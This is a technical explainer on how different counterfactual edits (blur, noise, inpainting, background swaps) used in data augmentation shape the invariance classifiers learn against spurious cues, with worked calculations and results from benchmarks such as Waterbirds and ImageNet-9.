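# How the choice of counterfactual perturbation shapes the invariance a model learns

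## Spurious cues and how edited examples teach a model to ignore them

Machine-learning models trained on labelled examples often rely on features that accompany a label without determining it. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation, and a model's reliance on it a shortcut. One common remedy is to train on altered copies of the examples, in which the unwanted feature changes but the correct label stays the same. For instance, the background of a photograph can be blurred or swapped for another. These copies are counterfactual because they show what the input would have looked like had one part been different. A feature can be altered in many ways, and a model that has learned to ignore one kind of alteration may still react to others.

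The standard example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that the label depends on. The background is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. Which feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the same photographs were sorted by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. The survey also gives the example of a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, and Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count parts of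 objects and objects that tend to appear alongside the target as spurious cues too.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the training examples. That objective doesn't specify which pixels the model should use. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) built the Waterbirds benchmark around this example. In its training set, the background matches the bird in 4,555 of 4,795 images, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95 percent of the time. Learning about birds can improve on that rule in only the other 240 images.

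This makes the shortcut good enough, but it does not explain why a model would prefer the scenery when a rule based on the bird would be right on every image. Part of the explanation is that some features are easier to extract than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it), and finds that models can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. Water tends to fill much of the frame with similar colours, while the shape of a bill takes up few pixels and varies with species and pose. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw data, which is often background or colour. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026),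 a shortcut also becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rises.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that training favors a spurious cue in one simple case. They study a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is informative alone. The third entry represents the background and equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. During training, the network's weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the matching examples with a large margin, they contribute little further error, so learning slows and the true feature remains suppressed. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the strings get longer, which makes the correlation extreme, accuracy tends to 1 on the matching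 examples and to 0 on the conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the true feature had the cue been absent. For a constant λ, they offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true feature but does not forget the cue.

### Editing the bird photograph

An edit, or perturbation, is a deliberate change to part of an input that creates a new training or test example. Suppose a mask *m* has the value 1 on the bird's pixels and 0 everywhere else, and let *b* be some filling, such as plain grey or another scene. With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, there are two obvious ways to combine the filling with the photograph *x*:

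label-keeping edit: x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b

label-removing edit: x″ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ b

A label-keeping edit changes the cue and leaves the original label correct. For example, a gull moved from the sea to a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. A label-removing edit takes away the core feature, so the original label is no longer correct. If the gull is removed from the picture and the sea is left in, "waterbird" is wrong. A label-flipping edit, which is often possible with text, is a small change that makes a different label correct, as when "wonderful" becomes "dreadful" in a film review.

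Papers use these names inconsistently. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses "counterfactual" only for images without the object and calls the copies that keep their label "factual". *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses "counterfactual" for images with a new background, which is nearly the opposite.

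Whether an edit keeps or removes the label also depends on how carefully it is made. A careless mask can cut off the duck's bill or webbed feet along with the water. If the resulting image stays in the training set as a label-keeping copy, it is a false accept, meaning an edit that passed as harmless although it changed the core feature. Label-removing edits can remove too little, because a grey patch in the outline of a duck still looks much like a duck. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues dealt with this by removing the whole rectangle around the object rather than its exact shape.

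### Two ways to train on an edited copy

Augmentation adds the edited copies to the training data under their original labels. Write *h* for the model, ℓ for the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) and xᵢ′ for the edited copy of example xᵢ with label yᵢ. Training then minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ′), yᵢ)

A consistency penalty instead compares the model's response to the photograph with its response to the copy, and punishes any difference:

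Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ D(h(xᵢ), h(xᵢ′))

Here D measures distance and λ (unrelated to the λ in the proof above) sets the strength of the penalty. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) analyses both objectives, though its penalty compares the model's internal representations of the two images rather than its final predictions. The penalty term does not contain yᵢ, so it also works on unlabelled photographs. Yadav and colleagues use a related method, in which training makes the representations of one bird on two generated backgrounds more similar and those of different images less similar.

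Both formulas assume that the edit keeps the label. Yang and colleagues write this assumption as P(y | x) = P(y | x′) and see no reason to limit λ where it holds. Where some edits change the label, λ must stay finite so that the model can depart from the constraint when the label changes. A label-removing edit needs a separate loss, because either formula would train the model to classify an empty sea as a waterbird. Chang and colleagues use −log(1 − p(y | x″)), where p is the model's predicted probability. This loss is small only when the model gives the original label a low probability on the image without the bird.

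The aim of training on edits that keep the label is counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction stays the same when only the background changes.

### What the edits change and what they leave

The methods differ in the filling *b*. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) set out the simplest choices: a constant value, random noise, or a blur that averages each pixel with its neighbours. These fillings were used to delete regions of an image and explain a model's decisions by observing the output, and much of what researchers know about fillings comes from that line of work. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hide parts of images for the same reason in *Hide and Seek*, and the first three rows of the table draw on their account of what each simple filling leaves behind.

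| Edit | What it changes in the chosen region | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine detail and texture | Coarse colour and brightness; a blue lake becomes a blue haze |
| Noise | Every pixel, which takes a random value | The region's outline, now full of visible static |
| Constant fill | All colour and structure, in favour of black, white, grey or an average colour | The region's outline, around an unnaturally flat patch |
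| Inpainting | The old content, in favour of plausible new content from a generative model | The surroundings, plus whatever the generator associates with them |
| Resampling from other examples | The cue's value, which now comes from another photograph | A realistic cue that need no longer match the label; seams from cutting and pasting |
| Object-level edit | One whole object, which the edit removes or replaces | The rest of the scene, including any shadow or reflection that the mask missed |

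In the noise row, noise replaces the region. Adding noise on top of the original pixels leaves a fainter version of the cue. The last row overlaps with the others because it concerns what to cut out rather than how to fill it. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), for example, finds whole objects with a segmentation model and then inpaints them. It avoids simpler fillings because a blur can preserve a region's meaning and a patch of colour can add a new one. Other edits don't fit neatly into one row. Chang and colleagues shuffle a region's pixels, which keeps the mix of colours but destroys their arrangement. Tokas and colleagues include a filling that rotates the hue by 180 degrees but leaves edges and texture unchanged.

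The same filling methods can replace either the object or the background in an image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes with zero-valued pixels, noise, blur and inpainting in turn, giving four versions of the same label-removing edit. To swap backgrounds, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, separate the bird from the scenery, inpaint the hole the bird leaves, and paste a different bird on top.

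A realistic edit has its own risks, since it can put back the association it was meant to break. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) avoided learned inpainting when they built the benchmark in *Noise or Signal*, because an inpainting model might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

### Test sets and measures

To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection with a pixel-level mask for every bird, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each class stand on the matching background. In the validation and test sets each class is split evenly between water and land. *Mind the GAP* (2024)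 lists the group sizes:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of these four groups the model handles worst. A rule that reads only the background scores 100 percent on the two matching groups and 0 on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0. Its average accuracy depends on how the test groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight them by their share of the training data, which would give this rule 95 percent, whereas the plain average that Roder and Schweighofer report would give it 50. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore not always comparable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025)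 uses both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels.

ImageNet-9, the benchmark from Xiao and colleagues, groups part of the large ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Four of its versions recur in the literature:

- Original leaves the photograph as it is.
- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another image of the same class.
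- Mixed-Rand takes the background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next takes it from the next class in a fixed order, so that every bird gets a background from the same wrong class.

Mixed-Same is needed because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and small traces of the old scene, which could lower accuracy even for a model that doesn't use backgrounds. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these defects, so the difference in accuracy between them is a fairer measure of reliance on the background than a comparison with Original. Chang and colleagues describe Mixed-Rand as always using a background from a different class, but in the original paper the class is random, so roughly one background in nine should match by chance.

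In a conflict test, the cue points to the wrong label, as with a waterbird in a forest or any image in Mixed-Next. In an erasure test, the cue is absent, as with a bird on plain black. Park, Lee and colleagues built both kinds of test in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) by laying artificial textures over small photographs. On the conflict images, they record both how often the model is right and how often it picks the texture's class, which helps separate errors caused by the texture from other errors. Both kinds of test have flaws. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows conflict images in which one cue is much clearer than the other, and a model may do worse on a blank background simply because it had none in its training data.

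A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose every edited training copy has a grey background. A model could classify by the bird when the background is grey and by the background otherwise. That rule gets every grey copy right and satisfies the consistency penalty on the 95 percent of photographs whose background matches the bird. The model would do well on an erasure test with grey backgrounds but misclassify a gull in a forest. A model can also learn to ignore one spurious cue while still relying on another. The coverage of a set of edits is the set of spurious cues they vary, and edits to the scenery do not teach a model to ignore, say, a second object that tends to appear next to the target. An evaluation of each kind of edit should therefore establish which changes a model ignores after training on it and which still mislead it.

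## What a set of edits asks a model to ignore

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave counterfactual invariance a formal definition. Let Z be the cue, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

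except in cases of probability zero. For a gull photographed at sea, the definition covers the same gull in the same pose against every background that could occur. It does not require the model to be accurate. A model that calls every photograph a landbird is perfectly invariant.

Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model can use only the part of the input that the cue does not affect. In Waterbirds that part is easy to find, because the bird's pixels stay the same whatever the background. In a product review, the writer's mood may affect almost every sentence, so the model may have little left to use.

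### The pairs that edits supply

Training on edits rewards equal predictions only on the pairs that the edits produce from training inputs, which is much less than the definition requires.

Blurring the background pairs a photograph of a gull at sea with one of the gull on a hazy sea, and a photograph of a gull in a forest with one of the gull in a hazy forest. A model can give the same label to both images in each pair and still call the first gull a waterbird and the second a landbird, because no pair connects sea with forest. Painting the background grey connects them, since both photographs become a gull on grey, but this has an effect only if the training set contains waterbirds on land, and the Waterbirds dataset has few. Swapping in a random background creates the missing pairs directly.

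Even edits to the right cue can miss some of its values. In an example from *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022), a model predicts whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product is the spurious cue. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The tenth is sarcastic and writes positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. An annotator asked to reverse the opinion in a positive review will assume the author is straightforward and write a negative version. But the author may be sarcastic, so the true set of counterfactuals also includes a neutral version. Training on the edited data therefore doesn't require the model's output on neutral reviews to match its output on the others.

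Mouli and colleagues prove that editing an input under its most likely reading never imposes a stronger invariance than the definition does, and can impose a strictly weaker one. To address this, they propose giving annotators several plausible readings.

### A sign of invariance in unedited data

Edits can be hard to make, especially in text, so Veitch and colleagues also studied how invariance appears in ordinary data that records each example's cue. They found that this depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

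A film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the text, so the star rating causes the review. If the cue is genre, an invariant model's output f(X) must be independent of genre Z among reviews with the same rating Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so the text causes the votes. Sentiment, the cue here, may be linked to the votes through a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful, and people who read book reviews may vote more generously. The output must then be independent of sentiment across all reviews, written f(X) ⊥ Z. If the link instead comes from sample selection and is purely spurious, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where Y is now the votes.

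A photograph can be either the cause or the effect of its label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, point out that the picture causes the label when a person labels an existing picture, but the label causes the picture when it refers to the real object in front of the camera. Waterbirds fits the second description, since the bird's species was fixed before anyone took the photograph. The model's predictions should therefore be independent of the background within each class. Requiring independence across all images would rule out even a perfect classifier, because the correct answers themselves depend on the background. Among the training images, 85 percent of those with a water background show waterbirds, against 2 percent of those with a land background.

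Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty on the distance between the model's output distributions at different cue values. They tested both penalties on the language model BERT. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and" in clothing reviews, and the choice of suffix correlated with the review's score. The label causes the text here, so the within-class penalty was the right one. With it, swapping the suffixes changed only 1.4 percent of predictions. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8 percent, and that penalty also reduced accuracy. On natural reviews where the label again caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

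The condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a model gets half of all waterbirds right only on water and the other half right only on land. Its accuracy on waterbirds is 50 percent on either background, so within that class its output is independent of the background. Yet changing the background changes the prediction for every waterbird. This can happen because the condition constrains only the distribution of outputs, while invariance requires the output for each input to stay the same. Veitch and colleagues add that independence can hold by accident when some cue values never appear in the training data, or when an unrecorded factor influences both the cue and the input.

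Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a two-valued model gives the same answer at two values of the cue. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use only features the cue does not affect. If the cue affects every feature, only constant functions are invariant.

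"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero among all the mathematically possible models. Real datasets are not random draws from that space, and the suffix experiment shows that the penalty can work well in practice. Still, the proofs are a good reason to check invariance on edited inputs instead of inferring it from group statistics. Veitch and colleagues note that training on counterfactual pairs avoids this problem, because each pair compares two versions of one input.

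### Which changes in the data it protects against

Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for what they call causally compatible distributions, which have the same causal structure and label proportions and differ only in the common cause or selection rule that links label and cue. When the label causes the input, the invariant model that is most accurate on the training distribution is also the most accurate invariant model on every compatible distribution. When the input causes the label, the result needs extra assumptions, including that the association between label and cue is purely spurious.

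Waterbirds comes close to meeting these conditions. Waterbirds make up 23 percent of its training set and 22 percent of its test set, and the main difference between the sets is how often the background matches the bird. The guarantee does not cover a new camera, a new species or a large change in the share of waterbirds.

An invariant model can also lose accuracy that it could safely have kept. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, with detail that makes it more helpful. An invariant model has to discard that detail because sentiment influenced it, even if it would improve predictions in every setting. The best invariant model therefore does not always have the best worst-case performance. Veitch and colleagues prove that it does when the association is purely spurious and every cue value in the data appears with more than one label.

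In their tests on product reviews, ordinary models lost accuracy quickly as the link between sentiment and label moved away from its training value. When the text caused the label, the ordinary model did worse than chance on the test furthest from that value. Models with the matching penalty stayed much more accurate as the link changed, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

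### A worked example

A small calculation makes the differences between edits concrete. It is original, though the set-up is close to one that Joshi and He (2021) analyse in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model sees two numbers:

core c = y + noise of variance 1

cue s = y + noise of variance 0.25

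The two noises are independent. The cue is the less noisy signal, so a model trained only to predict y will rely on it. The model computes w₁c + w₂s, with no intercept, and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights are fit by least squares on a training set large enough to ignore sampling error.

An edit changes the cue in some or all of the training examples and keeps the label. Only two averages matter. Let r be the average of s·y, which measures how strongly the cue still tracks the label, and let q be the average of s². The average of c² is 2 and the average of c·y is 1. The average of c·s equals r, because the noise in the core is independent of the cue. The least-squares conditions are then

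2w₁ + r·w₂ = 1

r·w₁ + q·w₂ = r

and their solution is

w₁ = (q − r²) / (2q − r²)

w₂ = r / (2q − r²)

Without edits, r = 1 and q = 1.25, so w₁ = 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 and w₂ = 1/1.5 = 0.67.

Now reverse the cue at test time, so that s = −y + noise. The model's output multiplied by y has mean w₁ − w₂ and variance w₁² + 0.25w₂², and the prediction is right when this product is positive. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

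accuracy with reversed cue = Φ( (w₁ − w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.25w₂²) )

For the unedited model this is Φ(−1.34), or 9 percent. The table gives the same calculation for six edits. "Half" means half of the training examples have an edited cue, which happens when every original gets one edited copy.

| Edit to the cue | r | q | Weights (core, cue) | Accuracy, cue agrees | Accuracy, cue erased | Accuracy, cue reversed |
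|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.25 | 0.17, 0.67 | 99% | 84% | 9% |
| Halved in strength ("blur"), half | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.22, 0.75 | 99% | 84% | 11% |
| Noise of variance 1 added, half | 1 | 1.75 | 0.30, 0.40 | 97% | 84% | 39% |
| Set to zero, half | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375, 0.50 | 97% | 84% | 39% |
| Redrawn from the whole population, half | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.44, 0.22 | 93% | 84% | 69% |
| Redrawn from the whole population, all | 0 | 1.25 | 0.50, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
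| Redrawn within the same class, all | 1 | 1.25 | 0.17, 0.67 | 99% | 84% | 9% |

Halving the cue barely helps, because a weaker cue still predicts the right label and the model can compensate with a larger weight. Halving it in every training example would double the weight on the cue to 1.33 and lower accuracy with a full-strength reversed cue to 4 percent.

Noise preserves the link between cue and label (r is still 1) but makes the cue less reliable. In the formulas, it acts only through q, just as a penalty on the square of the cue's weight would. This is an instance of a broader result in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022), which reduces augmentation in linear models to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

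The weight on the cue disappears only when r is zero, and only redrawing the cue from the whole population in every example brings r to zero. Redrawing it in half of the examples leaves the original association intact in the other half, and the model still uses the cue.

The order of the rows depends on how strong each edit is, so it is not a general ranking. Adding noise of variance 4 to half of the examples would give 71 percent with a reversed cue, slightly better than redrawing on half. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general statement for linear Gaussian models in which a hidden common cause links input and outcome. Adding random noise that leaves the true outcome unchanged never increases the bias from that common cause, and reduces it only if the noise moves the input along the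 spurious features. Choosing noise that reduces the bias therefore takes some knowledge of which features are spurious.

### Erasing the cue and reversing it

Every model in the table scores 84 percent when the cue is erased. With s = 0 the output is just w₁c, and its sign doesn't depend on the size of w₁ as long as w₁ is positive. An erasure test therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows a reversed cue nine times in ten from one that ignores the cue altogether. A conflict test can, with scores from 9 to 84 percent. (Squared error on erased inputs would separate the models somewhat, because it does depend on the size of w₁, but classification benchmarks usually report accuracy.)

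The same difference between tests lies behind a dispute about image classifiers. In the standard conflict images, an algorithm gives the shape of one object the texture of another, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often choose the texture's class. The usual score, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* sets it out, is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where each N counts the images on which the model picked that cue's class. The score leaves out images on which the model picked neither class. A network that recognised ten shapes in a thousand images and no textures would have a perfect shape bias.

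Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue for removing one kind of information at a time. They object that the conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. In their tests, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

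The worked example shows that the two findings can both be true. The unedited model keeps 85 percent of its accuracy when the cue disappears (84 out of 99), yet it almost always follows the cue when cue and core disagree. Good accuracy without the cue shows that the model can use another signal, but not which signal it follows when both are present.

In a removal test, the drop in accuracy also depends on how much useful information the edit destroyed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They describe each image with a fixed set of handcrafted features and compute J, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them. They measure the damage done by an edit as 1 − J(edited)/J(clean). When they compared blur with a smooth distortion of shape at similar levels of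 damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to the blur, which again suggests a reliance on texture. They also replaced the shuffled grid with the smooth distortion, so the correction is not the only difference between the two studies. Either way, the result of a removal test depends heavily on the choice of edit.

### Redrawing the cue within a class

In the last row of the table, every waterbird gets the background of another waterbird, and nothing changes. The core and the cue were already independent within each class, so the edited data have the same distribution as the original data, and r and q stay the same. The model learns from augmentation only through the examples' labels, and the cue predicts the label exactly as well after this edit as before.

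A consistency penalty can still have an effect, because the two inputs it compares have the same core but different noise in the cue. Their outputs differ by w₂ times the difference between two independent noise terms, so the average squared difference is 2 × 0.25 × w₂² = 0.5w₂². Adding this penalty with weight λ to the loss on the original data raises q from 1.25 to 1.25 + 0.5λ and leaves r at 1. With λ = 1, the weights become (0.30, 0.40) and accuracy with a reversed cue rises from 9 to 39 percent, the same as in the noise row. With λ = 10, that accuracy reaches 79 percent.

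Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proposed a penalty of this kind for photographs. They group images that share both a class and an identity, such as several pictures of one person, and penalise the variance of the predictions within each group. In one example, they made photographs of people with glasses lower in quality than photographs of people without, and trained a network to detect glasses. Its error was about 2 percent on test images with the same link between glasses and quality, and about 65 percent when they reversed that link.

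Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, prove a related result for a regression problem in which the cue equals the target during training. Their edit weakens the cue and adds noise to it. With the values from their simulation, their formula for plain augmentation gives weights of about 0.48 on the core feature and 0.70 on the cue, and more data does not help. Penalizing the difference in loss between each original and its edited copy drives the cue's weight to zero as the penalty grows. Their test sets the cue to zero, so the only error it can detect comes from the core feature's weight, which is too small.

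The example can also show why the mismatched penalty backfired in the experiments on reviews. The label causes both features here, so the right condition is independence within each class. If we instead require the output to be uncorrelated with the cue across the whole population, the best model has weights (0.17, −0.13). The weight on the cue is negative because correct answers are themselves correlated with the cue, and the model has to cancel that correlation. Its accuracy is 57 percent on ordinary data and 95 percent with the cue reversed, so it still depends on the cue.

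### What a linear model leaves out

A linear model applies the same weight to the cue in every input, so if its output is the same for s and s/2, that weight must be zero. A strong consistency penalty with blurred copies would therefore make the model in the worked example ignore the cue completely. A neural network, however, can learn to treat sharp and hazy water alike and still distinguish water from forest. The calculation therefore overstates how well consistency penalties work with weak edits, and experiments on real networks are needed to measure how much invariance such networks learn when edits only degrade the cue.

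Features can also work in combination. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes reviews that express approval as "is great" or "isn't disappointing", and disapproval as "isn't great" or "is disappointing". If both forms are equally common, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, and a linear model would give both a weight of zero, but changing either one reverses the meaning. A check on single features could therefore miss a cue that a network uses together with another feature.

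The calculation also considers only the final weights, not the process of learning. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) reports an experiment where that process seems to matter. The training images were cats and dogs with an artificial mark whose position differed slightly between the classes. Random shifts of the mark sometimes left the two sets of positions separate, so the mark still identified the class, much as a cue redrawn within its class does. Even then, accuracy on images without the mark could improve. A plausible explanation is that a moving mark is harder for a network to learn, which gives it more time to learn the animal's features. Since the test images had no mark, this was an erasure test, and it did not show how the network would classify a cat with a dog's mark.

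## A direct comparison of ways to fill in the object or the background

In 2021, Chang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring how much the choice of filling matters to a deep network. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers with nine fillings, five for a removed object and four for an altered background, and tested them on photographs whose backgrounds had changed. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

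### The training objective

As before, *m* marks the object's pixels, x′ is the copy with an altered background and x″ is the copy with the object removed. The filling can be random, and it can depend on the pixels that stay, as an inpainter's output does. The full objective adds the losses for the photograph and both copies with equal weight:

ℓ(h(x), y) + ℓ(h(x′), y) − log(1 − p(y | x″))

Chang and colleagues tried two alternatives to the last term, the loss for the label-removing copy. The first pushed the model towards equal probabilities for all classes, because it has no class for an empty scene, but this did little to remove the spurious correlation. The second pushed it towards zero probability for the original class and equal probabilities for the rest, which worked less well than the loss they kept.

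When there are only two classes, as in Waterbirds, 1 − p(waterbird) equals p(landbird), so this loss amounts to labelling an empty sea "landbird" and an empty forest "waterbird". The edited copies teach the reverse of the association in the original photographs. If the two associations cancel, the background has less influence, but that is different from the model never having learned to use it. With nine classes the effect is weaker, because the loss rules out one class without specifying which other class is right.

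### What each filling keeps

When the object is removed, the grey filling sets every pixel in its region to the middle of the brightness range, and the noise filling combines coarse random blotches with fine static. Neither keeps anything of the object inside the region. Shuffling keeps the object's colours, so a mallard becomes a patch of brown, green and white static.

Tiling takes the largest rectangle of background that does not touch the object and repeats it over the hole. This preserves the scene's real colours and fine texture but leaves visible seams. The fifth method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to complete pictures with missing parts. The GAN continues the surrounding colours and textures into the hole.

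Noise and shuffling work the same way on backgrounds as on objects. A shuffled sea stays mostly blue, so its colour can still predict the label, whereas noise removes that link along with everything else. Another method replaces the background with a tiled one from an image of a different class in the same training batch. This keeps real scenery but breaks its usual link with the label, and even slightly reverses it, because the new background never comes from an image of the right class.

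The remaining background filling is adversarial, meaning a change calculated to make the model err. For each pixel, the fast gradient sign method works out which direction of change would increase the model's loss. It then moves every background pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε (1 − m) ⊙ sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y))

The attack adds a fine pattern aimed at whatever the network currently responds to, and the scene keeps its layout. Chang and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.15 to 0.9. They also tried a slower attack that takes many small steps, and it performed about the same.

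### Results on three datasets

On ImageNet-9, the hardest test is Mixed-Next, in which every background comes from a wrong class. For Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues report average accuracy on the mismatched half of the test set, rather than worst-group accuracy. Most birds in that half are landbirds, so a model that called every bird a landbird would reach 78 percent.

The third dataset, Caltech Camera Traps, contains photographs of 15 classes of animal against natural backgrounds, taken by cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The test uses 23,275 photographs from locations that do not appear in training. Some animals are much more common than others, so the score is AUC, which is roughly the percentage chance that the model ranks an image of a class above an image of something else, so random guessing scores 50.

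The table gives the mean of three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next | Waterbirds, backgrounds flipped | Camera traps, new locations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 (0.6) | 76.1 (0.4) | 70.2 (1.2) |
| Object: grey | 48.8 (0.3) | 81.9 (4.9) | 69.7 (2.5) |
| Object: noise | 49.3 (1.1) | 73.2 (1.2) | 70.8 (2.7) |
| Object: shuffled | 48.4 (0.5) | 71.7 (0.6) | 68.9 (1.5) |
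| Object: tiled over | 45.9 (0.1) | 81.6 (3.6) | 70.4 (2.8) |
| Object: inpainted | 50.0 (0.4) | 85.6 (0.3) | 70.1 (2.1) |
| Background: noise | 53.0 (2.5) | 80.7 (0.2) | 70.9 (1.6) |
| Background: shuffled | 53.3 (0.7) | 79.6 (0.5) | 70.8 (1.9) |
| Background: from another class | not tested | not tested | 70.8 (0.9) |
| Background: adversarial | 47.9 (2.5) | 69.3 (1.5) | 71.9 (1.8) |
| Best combination | 55.5 (2.1) | 90.6 (0.0) | 74.0 (1.0) |

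The best combinations all include a gradient penalty, a training term that increases the loss when the model's score for the correct class is sensitive to background pixels. The penalty is combined with inpainted objects and shuffled backgrounds on ImageNet-9, with inpainted objects and noise backgrounds on Waterbirds, and with tiled objects only on the camera traps. The combinations mostly use edits that had already done well in the same tests, so their scores may be slightly inflated.

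Some of these differences are far larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, inpainting the object gained 9.5 points and the adversarial background lost 6.8. Filling with grey gained 5.8 points, but its results varied so much that three runs are weak evidence. On the camera traps, all nine fillings scored between 68.9 and 71.9, with standard deviations of up to 2.8. The adversarial background scored highest of the nine, but that could easily be chance. The gradient penalty did as well (72.2) without any edited images.

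The camera traps also test the effect of the background less directly, because a new location can change the lighting and obstructions as well as the scenery. Tiling the object raised AUC from 82.1 to 86.2 at locations the model had seen in training, but made almost no difference at new ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations exist even within familiar locations, because the backgrounds vary widely, the animals are small in the frame and the training set is small. They also point out that nobody had adapted the GAN to this kind of photograph.

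### Why some fillings did harm

Four results were clearly worse than training with no edits: tiled objects on ImageNet-9, and noise objects, shuffled objects and adversarial backgrounds on Waterbirds. But tiled objects did fairly well on Waterbirds, and noise objects helped slightly on ImageNet-9.

Tiling the object may have failed because of how the ImageNet-9 tests were built. Xiao and colleagues took the backgrounds for all the Mixed tests from photographs in which they had tiled scenery over the original object. A network trained to reject the label "dog" for a tiled dog scene may therefore also reject it when a real dog appears on such a background. Chang and colleagues left backgrounds from other classes out of that comparison because the test images are constructed the same way, which would have given this filling an unfair advantage.

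The scores fit this explanation. Tiling lowered the score by 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the tiled scene comes from the correct class, but by only 1.6 on Mixed-Next, where it never does. It barely changed the score on unaltered photographs (81.9 against 82.0). No experiment has isolated this cause, but if the explanation is right, the result reflects an overlap between training edits and test images more than a general weakness of tiling.

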